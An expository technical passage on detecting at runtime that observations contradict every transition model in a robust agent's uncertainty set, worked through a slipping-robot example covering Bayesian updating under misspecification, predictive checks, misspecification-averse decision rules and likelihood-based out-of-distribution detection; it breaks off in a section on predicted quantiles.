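# Detecting at runtime that observations contradict every model in an agent's uncertainty set

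## What is an uncertainty set, and when do observations contradict all of it?

An agent that plans ahead, such as a robot choosing a route, relies on a model of its environment, which is a rule for what is likely to follow from each possible action. Since the model may be wrong, researchers in control and machine learning have developed cautious methods that plan with many candidate models at once and pick the behaviour whose worst result across the candidates is best. This works as long as one of the candidates is right. Runtime detection of misspecification is the attempt to notice, from observations made while the agent acts, that all the candidates are wrong.

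The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$ and moves to a next state $s'$. A transition model $P$ gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Each transition has a reward, and the return $R(\pi,P)$ is the policy's average total reward if $P$ is the true model, usually with later rewards given less weight.

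Suppose a robot has to cross a floor in 20 steps. It slips on each step with probability $p$ and loses one point per slip. Only $p$ is unknown to the robot's designers, and their test walks suggest it is between 0.05 and 0.10. But the floor is wet today, and the true value is 0.30. The robot could instead take a detour over carpet, where it never slips but loses four points for the extra time.

### Planning for the worst model

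The uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ contains the transition models that the agent treats as possible. For the robot, it contains one model for every $p$ from 0.05 to 0.10. A common way to build such a set, described in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), is to count how often each transition occurred in a dataset and admit every model whose probabilities lie within some margin of those frequencies. The margin depends on how much data there is. This gives an interval for each transition, and the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) treats these interval models as a standard type. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) starts from a nominal model, such as a simulator, and admits every model within a given distance of it.

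A robust Markov decision process is the problem of finding the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} R(\pi,P).$$

The solution is the pessimistic policy. For the robot, the worst model is $p=0.10$, under which it loses two points on average by crossing the floor. It would lose four by taking the carpet, so the pessimistic robot crosses the floor.

The same idea appears in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns its policy from a stored dataset and cannot try actions out while it learns. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give medical treatment as one motive, because accurate simulators of patients are hard to build and experiments on real patients can do harm. A dataset holds little information about actions that nobody took, so Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement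 Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, define the uncertainty set as the plausible models that agree with the data on the state-action pairs it contains. Pessimistic methods optimise against the worst of these models, or nearly the worst. Bayesian methods, which Ni and colleagues favour, weight the models by plausibility and optimise the average. Many practical pessimistic algorithms never define the set explicitly. They train several models and subtract a penalty from the reward where the models disagree, so anyone who wants to test such an agent's set must first decide what it contains.

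### The guarantee and its condition

Pessimism buys a lower bound. Write $P^*$ for the true environment. Then for every policy $\pi$,

$$P^*\in\mathcal P \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R(\pi,P^*)\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P).$$

If the uncertainty set contains the true model, the worst-case value over the set is a lower bound on the true performance, because the minimum of a collection is no larger than any of its members. When designers estimate the set from data, this bound holds only with some probability. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) states that if the set includes the true transition model with probability $1-\delta$, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true performance with at least that probability.

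In Grand-Clément's version, that probability refers to the random draw of the dataset from one fixed true model, so it accounts for an unlucky sample but not for anything that changed afterwards. Panaganti and colleagues list sensor noise, friction, mass, terrain and weather as things that can differ between a simulated mobile robot and the real one. More data from a dry floor would not make 0.30 a plausible slip chance; it would only shrink the interval around the wrong values.

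Misspecification means that $P^*$ is not in $\mathcal P$. The robot expects to lose at most two points but loses six on average, so the detour it rejected would have been better. Misspecification can also be harmless. If the true slip chance were 0.01, $P^*$ would still be outside the set, but the robot would do better than its bound. The condition $P^*\in\mathcal P$ is sufficient but not necessary for the bound to hold, so a monitor that tests this condition will sometimes raise a correct alarm about a harmless error.

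### Impossible observations and improbable runs

Observations can contradict an uncertainty set logically or statistically. A logical contradiction occurs when the agent observes something to which every model in the set gives probability zero. Suppose all of a robot's models include a wall between two rooms, and a single step takes the robot from one room into the other. If the sensors are sound, that one observation contradicts every model, with no risk of a false alarm. Suilen and colleagues note that algorithms for robust planning often assume graph preservation, meaning that a transition with probability zero under one model in the set has probability zero under all of them. Under that assumption, the monitor only has to look up each new transition in a fixed list of impossible ones.

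The robot's slips can never produce this kind of contradiction, because every model from 0.05 to 0.10 allows both outcomes. Even a hundred slips in a row have a positive probability, $10^{-100}$ under $p=0.10$. Many learned models have the same property. In a small experiment with a two-armed bandit, Ni and colleagues fit reward models with Gaussian outputs. A Gaussian gives positive density to every real number, so no reward is impossible under these models.

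In a statistical contradiction, each observation is possible, but the sequence as a whole is too improbable under every model in the set. A hundred slips in a row, for example, would be strong evidence against all of the models. Deciding how improbable is too improbable is difficult because any particular long sequence is improbable under every model, including the true one.

Statisticians work with the likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data actually observed. For a run of $n$ transitions,

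$$L_n(P)=\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}P(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The policy's action probabilities do not appear because they are the same under every model and cancel in any comparison. For the robot, a run with $k$ slips in $n$ steps has likelihood $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. If it slips six times in 20 steps, the likelihood of that exact run is about $4.9\times10^{-6}$ under the true value 0.30, about $2.3\times10^{-7}$ under 0.10 and about $7.6\times10^{-9}$ under 0.05. All three likelihoods are tiny, but their ratio is informative. The run is 22 times as probable under the true value as under 0.10, the best model in the set.

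To turn this into a decision, treat the claim that the set is right as a null hypothesis, the claim that a test keeps until the evidence against it is strong enough:

$$H_0:\ P^*\in\mathcal P.$$

A textbook null hypothesis often contains a single model. This one contains a whole collection, and rejecting it means rejecting every member, including the one that fits the data best. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps after which the monitor raises its alarm, with $\tau=\infty$ if it never does. The false-alarm probability $\alpha$ is the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm although the truth is in the set. Nobody knows which member would be the true one, so the designer has to choose a rule that satisfies

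$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \Pr\nolimits_P(\tau<\infty)\ \le\ \alpha.$$

The detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the misspecification to the alarm. If the misspecification starts after $\nu$ steps, the delay is $\tau-\nu$, with $\nu=0$ if the floor was wet from the start.

A simple rule illustrates the tradeoff between false alarms and detection delay. Suppose the monitor counts slips over the first 20 steps and raises an alarm if there are six or more. The probability of an alarm is 0.011 under $p=0.10$ and lower under every other model in the set, so $\alpha$ is about 1 percent. Under the true value of 0.30, the monitor raises an alarm with probability 0.58 and otherwise never detects the problem. Any alarm comes after 20 steps, when the robot has already finished crossing. Checking after every step could shorten the delay, but each additional check is another opportunity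 for a false alarm, and $\alpha$ has to cover all the checks together.

### Distance to the set

How fast evidence can build up depends on how far the truth lies from the models. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution $q$ to a model's distribution $m$,

$$D(q\,\|\,m)=\sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{m(x)},$$

in words, the average amount per observation by which the log-likelihood of the truth exceeds that of the model when the truth generates the data. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The order of the arguments matters here: the average runs over what really happens, because that is what the monitor gets to see.

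The distance to the set is the smallest such divergence, per observation, from the true environment to any model in the set. With several states and actions one has to average over the situations in which the agent finds itself. If $w(s,a)$ is the long-run share of steps on which it takes action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$d(P^*,\mathcal P)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \sum_{s,a}w(s,a)\,D\big(P^*(s,a)\,\|\,P(s,a)\big).$$

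A state-action pair that the agent never visits has weight zero, so an error in the models there, however large, adds nothing to the distance.

For the robot only slips count. The nearest model is $p=0.10$, and the distance is

$$0.30\,\ln\frac{0.30}{0.10}+0.70\,\ln\frac{0.70}{0.90}=0.30\ln 3+0.70\ln\tfrac79\approx 0.154\ \text{nats per step}.$$

The other end of the interval, 0.05, is about twice as far away, at 0.324. One can read the sum as a running score of the evidence for 0.30 over 0.10. Each slip adds $\ln 3\approx1.10$ to the score, and each firm step subtracts about 0.25. On the wet floor the score rises by 0.154 per step on average, and after 30 steps it is typically near 4.6, a likelihood ratio of about 100. If the slip chance were 0.10, the score would fall by about 0.116 per step on average. An actual monitor doesn't have the value 0.30, so it cannot compute this exact score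 and needs a test that works without that value.

A wider set is more likely to contain the truth, but it lowers the guaranteed return and is harder to contradict. If the designers had extended the interval to 0.20, the distance would have dropped from 0.154 to 0.028 nats per step, even though the truth would still have been outside the interval.

In a logical contradiction, the divergence is infinite because an event that every model rules out has positive probability in the true environment. Detection can still be slow. If the robot encounters the gap in the supposed wall only once in a thousand steps, detecting the contradiction will take a thousand steps on average.

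### One model for the whole run, or a new one at each step

The phrase "the truth is in the set" is ambiguous. On the fixed-model reading, one unknown model from the set governs the whole run. On the step-by-step reading, a different model from the set may govern each step. Suilen and colleagues call these static and dynamic uncertainty. The literature on interval Markov chains, which have no actions, uses other names. *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (2018) distinguishes "uncertain Markov chain" semantics, in which the distribution is the same at every visit to a state, from "interval Markov decision process" semantics, in which it may change from visit to visit.

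Suppose the robot walks 2,000 steps and slips 50 times in the first thousand and 100 times in the second. The step-by-step set can explain this with a slip chance of 0.05 in the first half and 0.10 in the second, but no single slip chance fits both halves. The best single value is 0.075, which predicts 75 slips in each half with a standard deviation of about 8, so the first count is three standard deviations too low and the second is three too high. The run is nearly 10,000 times less likely under 0.075 than under the changing sequence, and most tests of the fixed-model set would reject the set. If the designers meant their interval to cover a floor that is sometimes dry and sometimes damp, that rejection would be a false alarm.

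The choice between the two readings often doesn't affect planning. Grand-Clément proves that both give the same optimal worst-case return when the set is compact, as a closed interval is, and sa-rectangular, meaning that it puts no links between the probabilities at different state-action pairs. The choice doesn't affect the robot's plan either, because slipping never helps, so the worst-case slip probability is 0.10 at every step under both readings. A monitor does have to distinguish the readings, because they are different null hypotheses. The difference is mild for the wet floor, where the slip probability of 0.30 is outside the set under both readings and equally far from it, because 0.10 is the nearest permitted value at every step.

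Whether one model governs the whole run or the model may change at each step also determines whether the agent can learn from past observations. Grand-Clément gives an example with two models and two actions. Under one model, the first action always leads to a good state worth one point and the second to a bad state worth nothing. Under the other model, the outcomes are reversed. After each visit, the agent returns to the start and chooses again. If the model is fixed, the agent can guess once, see where it lands, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, that policy is worth about 4.29 points. If the model may change at each step, the agent can't learn which action is better, and the best it can guarantee is about 2.37 points, by tossing a coin every time. Now suppose the first action leads to the good state on one visit and the bad state on the next. If the model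 is fixed, the first visit rules out one model and the second rules out the other, which is a logical contradiction after two observations. If the model may change at each step, the same observations are consistent with the uncertainty set, even if the outcomes keep alternating forever.

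## Does an agent that keeps learning notice that all its models are wrong?

If one unknown model governs the whole run, an agent can use its observations to find out which model in its set fits best. The standard method is Bayesian updating. The agent starts with a prior, which gives each model $P$ a weight $\mu(P)$ so that the weights sum to one. After $n$ steps it replaces the prior with the posterior

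$$\mu_n(P)=\frac{\mu(P)\,L_n(P)}{\sum_{P'\in\mathcal P}\mu(P')\,L_n(P')}.$$

An agent that keeps updating its weights with Bayes' rule does not notice when all of its models are wrong. The rule's denominator makes the weights sum to one whatever the agent has observed, so the posterior depends only on how well the models fit relative to each other.

Suppose the robot has only two models, with slip chances of 0.05 and 0.10 per step, and gives them equal weight at first. It then slips six times in 20 steps. The odds are now about 30 to 1 in favour of 0.10, which gives that model a weight of 97 percent. Yet even under that model, the probability of six or more slips is only 0.011, and the posterior doesn't reflect this. If the models agree on the probability of an event, observing it doesn't even change the odds. For example, if both put the chance of a motor stall at one in a thousand per step,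 and the motor stalls on every second step, both likelihoods shrink by the same factor.

### Where belief ends up

More data makes this worse. Over a long run, the log odds between two models grow at a rate equal to the difference between their divergences from the truth. On the wet floor that difference is $0.324-0.154=0.170$ per step, so after 100 steps the odds for 0.10 are typically in the tens of millions to one. If the slip chance really were 0.10, the log odds would grow by only 0.021 per step, so the robot becomes sure of 0.10 about eight times faster on the wet floor, where that value is wrong, than it would where it is right.

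Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, a set he called the asymptotic carrier. If the true model is available, the carrier contains only that model. Otherwise it may contain several models, and the posterior need not settle among them. For example, if the true slip chance were about 0.072, the robot's two models would be equally far from the truth, and its belief would keep swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar concentration result for much richer collections of models, including collections that no finite list of parameters can describe.

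A finer set of models would not help the robot either. If the robot spread its prior over the whole interval from 0.05 to 0.10, its belief would concentrate near 0.10, as it would if 0.10 were correct.

In *Ecumenism in statistics* (1982), the statistician George Box separated estimation, which finds the best values within a model, from criticism, which looks for signs that the model itself is inadequate. He thought that Bayesian methods completely solve estimation and can help compare rival models, but that the essential part of criticism needs a different justification, based on how often a correct model would produce data like those observed. His earlier paper, *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), splits a Bayesian model into the posterior, which is used for estimation, and a predictive part, which is used for criticism. The predictive part is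 the probability that the prior and the models together gave to the data. It is also the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the agent already computes the number a monitor needs whenever it updates its beliefs.

Before any data came in, the robot's predictive probability of six or more slips, averaged over the two models, was about 0.006. A probability that low would be reason to doubt both models.

### Comparing real data with simulated data

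*Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (Rubin, 1984) argued that Bayesians should add frequency calculations of this kind to their tools. It also formally defined the version that became most popular, the posterior predictive check. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended the check and set out the computation. The procedure draws a model from the posterior, simulates a new dataset of the same size as the real one from that model, and computes a chosen statistic for both datasets. This is repeated many times. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as that of the real data. A value close to zero means that the fitted model rarely produces a statistic that large.

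In each repetition, the robot would draw a slip probability, simulate 20 steps and count the slips. It would draw 0.10 in about 97 of 100 repetitions. About 11 in 1,000 simulated runs would contain six or more slips, so the p-value is 0.011.

The check does not require a rival model. In a brain-imaging example, Gelman and colleagues fitted an image to counts in 22,464 detector bins. The best-fitting image left a total squared error, in standardised units, of about 30,000, above the rejection threshold of roughly 23,000. They rejected the model without having a better one. To those who say one should never do this, they replied that a shopper can refuse a defective product even if the shop has no other. An agent whose whole uncertainty set is wrong is in the same position, because it has no better model to switch to.

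David Draper, in a comment published with the paper, objected that alternatives come in anyway through the choice of statistic. This seems right, and it matters for a monitor. Suppose a robot with a broader prior gives equal weight to every fixed slip chance from 0 to 1, then takes ten firm steps followed by ten slips. No fixed slip chance makes such a run likely. Yet the p-value for the total number of slips is about 0.56, because the robot has just fitted its slip chance to that total. Comparing the first half of the run with the second would reveal the problem, but only a designer who had thought of a changing floor would pick that statistic. Draper also complained that a p-value doesn't show whether the misfit matters for the decision being made. Gelman and colleagues were more interested in whether a model is useful than in whether it is true, and they recommended statistics that reflect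 what the user wants to infer.

### Using the data only once

The total also passed the check because the robot used the same 20 steps to fit the model and to test it. When the model is correct, a well-calibrated p-value is below 0.05 in 5 percent of cases, below 0.10 in 10 percent, and so on. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) explains that posterior predictive p-values instead tend to cluster around 0.5, even when the model is correct. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) concludes that such checks often miss misspecification.

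Gelman and colleagues give the example of a linear model with 200 parameters fitted to 250 data points. The best fit leaves a squared error of 80, when the expected value is about 50. By the classical test, this is three standard deviations too high. A posterior predictive check that measures the error against models drawn from the posterior has a reference distribution three times as wide, so the same misfit is only one standard deviation from the mean. Gelman and colleagues did not consider this clearly a fault, because a misfit of that size may not harm practical conclusions. But an uncalibrated p-value is a poor basis for an alarm with a stated false-alarm probability.

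This problem hardly affects the two-model robot, because its models are not flexible enough to fit the data. A more flexible set makes the check less likely to detect that every model is wrong.

Statisticians have proposed several repairs:

- One can recalibrate the p-value afterwards so that it has the right distribution in large samples. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* reports an objection to this, which is that calibration alone does not necessarily make a check better at finding errors.
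- Mixed predictive checks, for models with several layers of parameters, simulate some of those parameters afresh. According to *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025), they remain too lenient, but usually less so. Combining them with cross-validation, in which one repeatedly leaves out part of the data and predicts it from the rest, gives valid p-values at a high computing cost.
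- A holdout check fits the model to one part of the data and tests it on another. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) describes it as calibrated under standard conditions. The price is a smaller dataset for fitting, which can make errors harder to detect. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* therefore proposes a divided version, which applies the split check to several portions of the data and pools the results.

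An agent that is already running can also use holdout checks. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) points out that the posterior from the first part of the data acts as a prior for checking the second part. An agent can repeat this at every step by predicting the next observation from all earlier ones, comparing the prediction with what happens, and only then updating. Gelman and colleagues credit Mike West with a predictive approach to sequential data as early as 1986.

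On the first step, the robot predicts a slip with probability 0.075, the average of its two models' predictions. This probability can rise as evidence comes in, but it remains a weighted average of the two predictions, so it can never exceed the larger one, 0.10. Over 20 steps, the robot therefore expects at most two slips, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, but it observes six. Multiplying the probabilities it assigned to what happened at each step gives the denominator of Bayes' rule again.

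This is not yet a proper alarm, for two reasons. First, a Bayesian prediction is calibrated on average over the prior, but the limit on false alarms has to hold under every model in the set. If the robot raised an alarm at five or more slips in 20 steps, the chance of a false alarm would be 2.3 percent averaged over its two models but 4.3 percent if the true slip probability were 0.10. Second, checking after every step adds to the risk of a false alarm. E-processes are designed to solve both problems, because their guarantee holds under every model in the set and at any stopping time.

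### An agent that becomes more cautious as its models fail

An agent could let its doubts about its models grow gradually and act on them, instead of raising an alarm. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025), an economics paper, studies such an agent. Its motivating example is a bet on a coin. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and a bet wins or loses one point. It has two models, with chances of heads of 0.9 and 0.4, while the true chance is 0.6. The 0.4 model is closer to the truth in divergence, so a Bayesian agent ends up betting on tails even though heads is more likely. It loses 0.2 points per round on average, while staying out would lose nothing.

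Lanzani's agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as usual, but evaluates its actions differently. Let $P_a$ be the distribution of outcomes $y$ that model $P$ gives for action $a$, and let $u(a,y)$ be the payoff. For a finite set of models, the value of the action is

$$V(a)=\sum_{P\in\mathcal P}\mu_n(P)\ \min_{q}\Big\{\mathbb E_q[u(a,y)]+\tfrac1\lambda\,D(q\,\|\,P_a)\Big\}.$$

Inside the braces, an imaginary opponent replaces the model's distribution with a worse one, $q$, and incurs a penalty for moving away from the model. The agent's concern for misspecification is $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the agent just maximises its expected payoff under the model. When $\lambda$ is very large, the opponent can choose almost any distribution over the outcomes that are possible under the model.

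The new element is that $\lambda$ depends on the evidence. After $n$ rounds,

$$\lambda_n=\frac{1}{c\,n}\,\ln\frac{\text{likelihood of the best alternative}}{\text{likelihood of the best model in }\mathcal P},$$

where the alternatives come from a much wider class that includes the truth, and $c$ is a positive constant. For the robot's run of six slips in 20 steps, the ratio is the 22 from before, and its logarithm is about 3.1, or 0.154 per step. In the long run, as long as the robot keeps walking on the wet floor, $\lambda$ approaches the distance to the set divided by $c$.

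Suppose the robot chooses between floor and carpet at every step. Each step on the carpet loses 0.2 points, which is the earlier four points spread over 20 steps. With its belief on 0.10 and no concern, the robot values a step on the floor at $-0.1$ and stays there. Under the formula, it switches to the carpet once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.5. With $c=0.05$, staying on the wet floor permanently would raise $\lambda$ to about 3.1, so the robot eventually leaves. The carpet causes no surprises, so while the robot walks on it, the average misfit per step falls, its concern fades, and it goes back to the floor. In the long run, it spends about half its steps on each.

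Lanzani finds such cycles in general, and proves that any long-run share of time spent on each action must balance concern against misfit in this way. He applies the result to central banks. A bank's models explain the effects of a conservative monetary policy well, so the bank gains confidence and adopts an aggressive policy. It then sees more variable inflation than its models allow for, and returns to a conservative policy.

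The long-run behaviour he derives depends on how fast the agent's concern grows relative to the average misfit. In each case, the agent settles on an action whose consequences none of its models describes correctly.

A lenient agent attributes too much of the misfit to chance, so its concern that its models are wrong shrinks toward zero relative to the average misfit. It eventually acts as if the closest model were true. A lenient robot would walk on the wet floor forever and lose 0.30 points per step.

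A demanding agent treats early failures like long-run ones, for instance by dividing the log-likelihood ratio by $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. If it settles on such an action, it prepares for the worst outcome that is possible under its models. A demanding robot would visit the wet floor less and less often. After about eight million steps, it would also start avoiding a floor with a true slip chance of 0.11, even though that floor is much better than the carpet and the models are only trivially wrong.

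The agent that divides by $n$, which Lanzani calls statistically sophisticated, falls in between. If it settles, it guards against moderate distortions of the closest model, with a concern that matches how badly that model fits. Lanzani proves that this rule can be both safe and consistent. A safe rule earns a long-run average payoff at most slightly below what the agent could guarantee against every possible outcome. Consistency means that the agent has almost no regret when its set is right or nearly right. In some decision problems, any uniformly more lenient or more demanding rule lacks one of these properties. The proof assumes that a single model fits best whatever the agent does. The robot doesn't quite meet this condition because all its models fit the carpet equally well.

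The right value of $c$ depends on the problem, so a designer still has to choose it. More caution can also make a mistake worse. In one of Lanzani's examples, a buyer doesn't realise that sellers with better goods ask for higher prices, so the buyer bids too low. Noticing that the model fits badly makes the buyer even less willing to take part. These results describe the long run and give no detection delay or false-alarm probability. They also assume that the true distribution of outcomes for each action never changes. The agent's choices also determine which errors it observes, as in the example of the robot on the carpet.

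### Caution without a test

An agent can also guard against models outside its set without ever checking whether it needs to. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give an axiomatic basis for choosing the action with the highest value of

$$V(a)=\min_{q}\Big\{\mathbb E_q[u(a,y)]+\kappa\,\min_{P\in\mathcal P}D(q\,\|\,P_a)\Big\}.$$

Here the opponent may choose any distribution, but incurs a penalty proportional to its distance from the set. The penalty weight $\kappa$ works in the opposite direction to Lanzani's $\lambda$, so a high $\kappa$ means little concern about misspecification. (The paper also uses the symbol $\lambda$ for this weight.) If $\kappa$ is infinite, only models inside the set count, and the agent follows the pessimistic policy. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call such an agent neutral towards misspecification.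 Worst-case planning over an uncertainty set is neutral in this sense, because it can be extremely cautious about which model in the set is right and still make no allowance for the possibility that none of them is.

Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, explain why simply adding nearby models to the set causes problems when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. To keep its plans consistent over time, an agent that plans for the worst case generally needs a set that allows a separate choice of model at each step, much like the step-by-step set. Adding all models within a given divergence and then expanding the set in this way brings in a great many implausible models, with hardly any restrictions on them. Hansen and Sargent therefore keep the original models and penalize departures from them, as in the formula above, but sum the penalties over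 time and discount later departures.

This kind of protection works from the first step, with no detection delay and no false alarms, but no value of $\kappa$ makes the robot use the floor on dry days and the carpet on wet ones. If $\kappa$ is below about 0.66, the robot always takes the carpet, and on a dry floor with a slip chance of 0.05 it needlessly loses 0.15 points per step for as long as it operates. If $\kappa$ is higher, it always takes the floor, even when the floor is wet.

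## Is a surprising observation a sign that the models are wrong?

To avoid the wet floor and still use the dry one, the robot needs a test that depends on what it observes. An obvious candidate is an alarm for improbable observations. The surprise of an observation $x$ under a model $m$ is $-\ln m(x)$, where $m(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under the model. If the slip probability under the model is 0.10, a slip has a surprise of 2.30 nats and a firm step has a surprise of 0.11 nats. Under a Gaussian model with a fixed variance, surprise equals the squared prediction error up to a scale factor and an additive constant, so monitors that threshold squared error are also surprise monitors.

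High surprise has two possible causes: the model may be wrong, or the environment may simply be hard to predict. Writing $-\ln m(x)$ as $-\ln q(x)+\ln\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}$ and averaging over the true distribution $q$ separates them:

$$\mathbb E_q[-\ln m(x)]=\underbrace{-\sum_x q(x)\ln q(x)}_{H(q)}+\underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}}_{D(q\,\|\,m)}.$$

The first term is the entropy of the true outcome, which is the average surprise even under a perfect model. Only the divergence measures model error, but the monitor observes the sum. On the wet floor, the average surprise under the 0.10 model is about 0.76 nats per step, of which 0.61 is entropy and 0.15 is model error.

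### Gravel and tile

Suppose the robot now walks on two other floors, with a single model for each. On gravel, the model gives a slip probability of 0.5, which is correct. Every outcome has a surprise of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, all of it entropy. On tile, the model gives a slip probability of 0.05, but the true value is 0.15. The average surprise is 0.493 nats, of which 0.423 is entropy and 0.070 is model error. Any threshold on average surprise low enough to reject the wrong model on tile also rejects the correct model on gravel.

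A threshold on single observations does no better. A threshold of 2 nats triggers no alarm on the gravel but triggers one at every slip on tile, where a slip has a surprise of 3.00 nats. Even if the tile model were right, the robot would slip on one step in 20, and each slip would trigger a false alarm. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dartboard on which every point is equally likely. Every throw lands on an improbable point, even though there is nothing left to learn about the board.

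The same problem affects neural networks that learn a probability density over images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The average surprise was 3.464 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 images but 2.389 for the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a house-number image was on average about 3,300 bits less surprising than a CIFAR-10 image. Two other kinds of network gave the same ordering. When a network was trained on house numbers instead, CIFAR-10 images were not less surprising than house numbers.

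Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this with the decomposition above. House numbers are simpler images, and their lower entropy can outweigh a large divergence. They concede that a poor fit may also contribute, because if the two kinds of image never overlap, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density and therefore infinite surprise.

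Later experiments support the entropy explanation. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) raised the entropy of the house-number images by adding random noise. A small amount made them almost perfectly separable from CIFAR-10. A real monitor doesn't know which images are unfamiliar, so their method uses a second network to compare each image with stored familiar ones, and adds more noise to images that are less similar. The method worked about as well when the density model received only the noise. The second network was therefore recognising the unfamiliar images, while the likelihood mostly reflected how much noise the method had added.

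### Subtracting the surprise that the model predicts

If a model is right, the average surprise of observations over a long run should be close to the model's entropy $H(m)$. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this into a test that rejects a batch of observations if its average surprise is too far above or below the model's entropy. They estimated the entropy from the training data and set the threshold by resampling familiar images held out of training.

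With the CIFAR-10 network, the test flagged 42 percent of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches, at a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent. But it failed with other networks. With one network trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged only about 1 percent of batches of letters, even with 25 images per batch. With another trained on celebrity faces, the average surprise was closer to the expected value for CIFAR-10 images than for new faces.

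The decomposition shows how this can happen. The average excess surprise is

$$\mathbb E_q[-\ln m(x)]-H(m)=D(q\,\|\,m)+H(q)-H(m).$$

To isolate the model error, the monitor would have to subtract the entropy of the true outcome, which it doesn't know. It subtracts the model's entropy instead, and the difference between the two can hide the error. On the two floors, the test gives these results, in nats per step:

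| Floor | Model | Truth | Average surprise | Model's entropy | Excess | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Tile | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.493 | 0.199 | 0.294 | 0.070 |
| Gravel, looser than expected | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.368 |

The test now accepts the correct gravel model and detects the error on tile, but it cannot detect any error on gravel. When the model's slip chance is 0.5, every outcome is equally surprising, so even a robot that slips on nine steps out of ten produces exactly the average surprise that the model predicts.

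A model that predicts too much noise can hide an error in its mean in the same way. Suppose the robot's model predicts that each step moves it forward by 50 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, but it actually moves 46 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The average squared error around the model's prediction is $3^2+4^2=25$, the same as the model's predicted variance of $5^2$. The average excess surprise is therefore zero, although the divergence is 0.51 nats per step, more than three times the divergence on the wet floor. After 100 steps the robot is about four metres short of where the model predicts. A monitor that looks for outliers is even more misleading, because only about 0.5 percent of steps fall in the model's most extreme 2 percent, fewer than if the model were right.

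This matters for cautious agents because designers who are unsure of a model often make its predictions wider. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a model with higher entropy has a larger set of typical observations, so data from another source is more likely to pass as typical.

### Density depends on the units

When observations are continuous, surprise has another defect, which a better model cannot remove. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a density depends on how one describes the observation. Suppose the robot records how far it slides in each slip, and the distance $x$ in centimetres has the density $e^{-x}$. A slide of 0.01 cm then has about 20 times the density of a slide of 3 cm. If the robot records the logarithm of the distance instead, the density becomes $xe^{-x}$, and the 3 cm slide has about 15 times the density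 of the 0.01 cm slide. The model is perfect in both cases and the two records contain the same information, but the 3 cm slide is more surprising when the robot records the distance, and the 0.01 cm slide is more surprising when it records the logarithm.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable relabelling can rank the points by density in any order. It can also make the density the same everywhere, in which case the typicality test accepts everything, as it does on gravel. They conclude that using density to find anomalies relies on unstated assumptions about which description is right. Their argument does not apply to the slips themselves, because an event with a positive probability keeps that probability under any relabelling.

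Better training does not necessarily help in practice either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a mixture of Gaussians fitted to image features became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images as the experimenters made its fit to familiar ones worse. A modern diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, could still be very bad at detecting unfamiliar images.

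### Checking predicted quantiles

A monitor can check where an observation fell in the predicted distribution instead of how probable it was. If a model has the cumulative distribution function $F$, the quantile of an observation $y$ is $F(y)$, the predicted probability of a value no larger than $y$. For continuous observations from a correct model, these quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1. With only two outcomes, the monitor has to add randomness to make them uniform. When the predicted slip chance is $p$, it replaces a firm step with a random number between 0 and $1-p$, and a slip with one between $1-p$ and 1.

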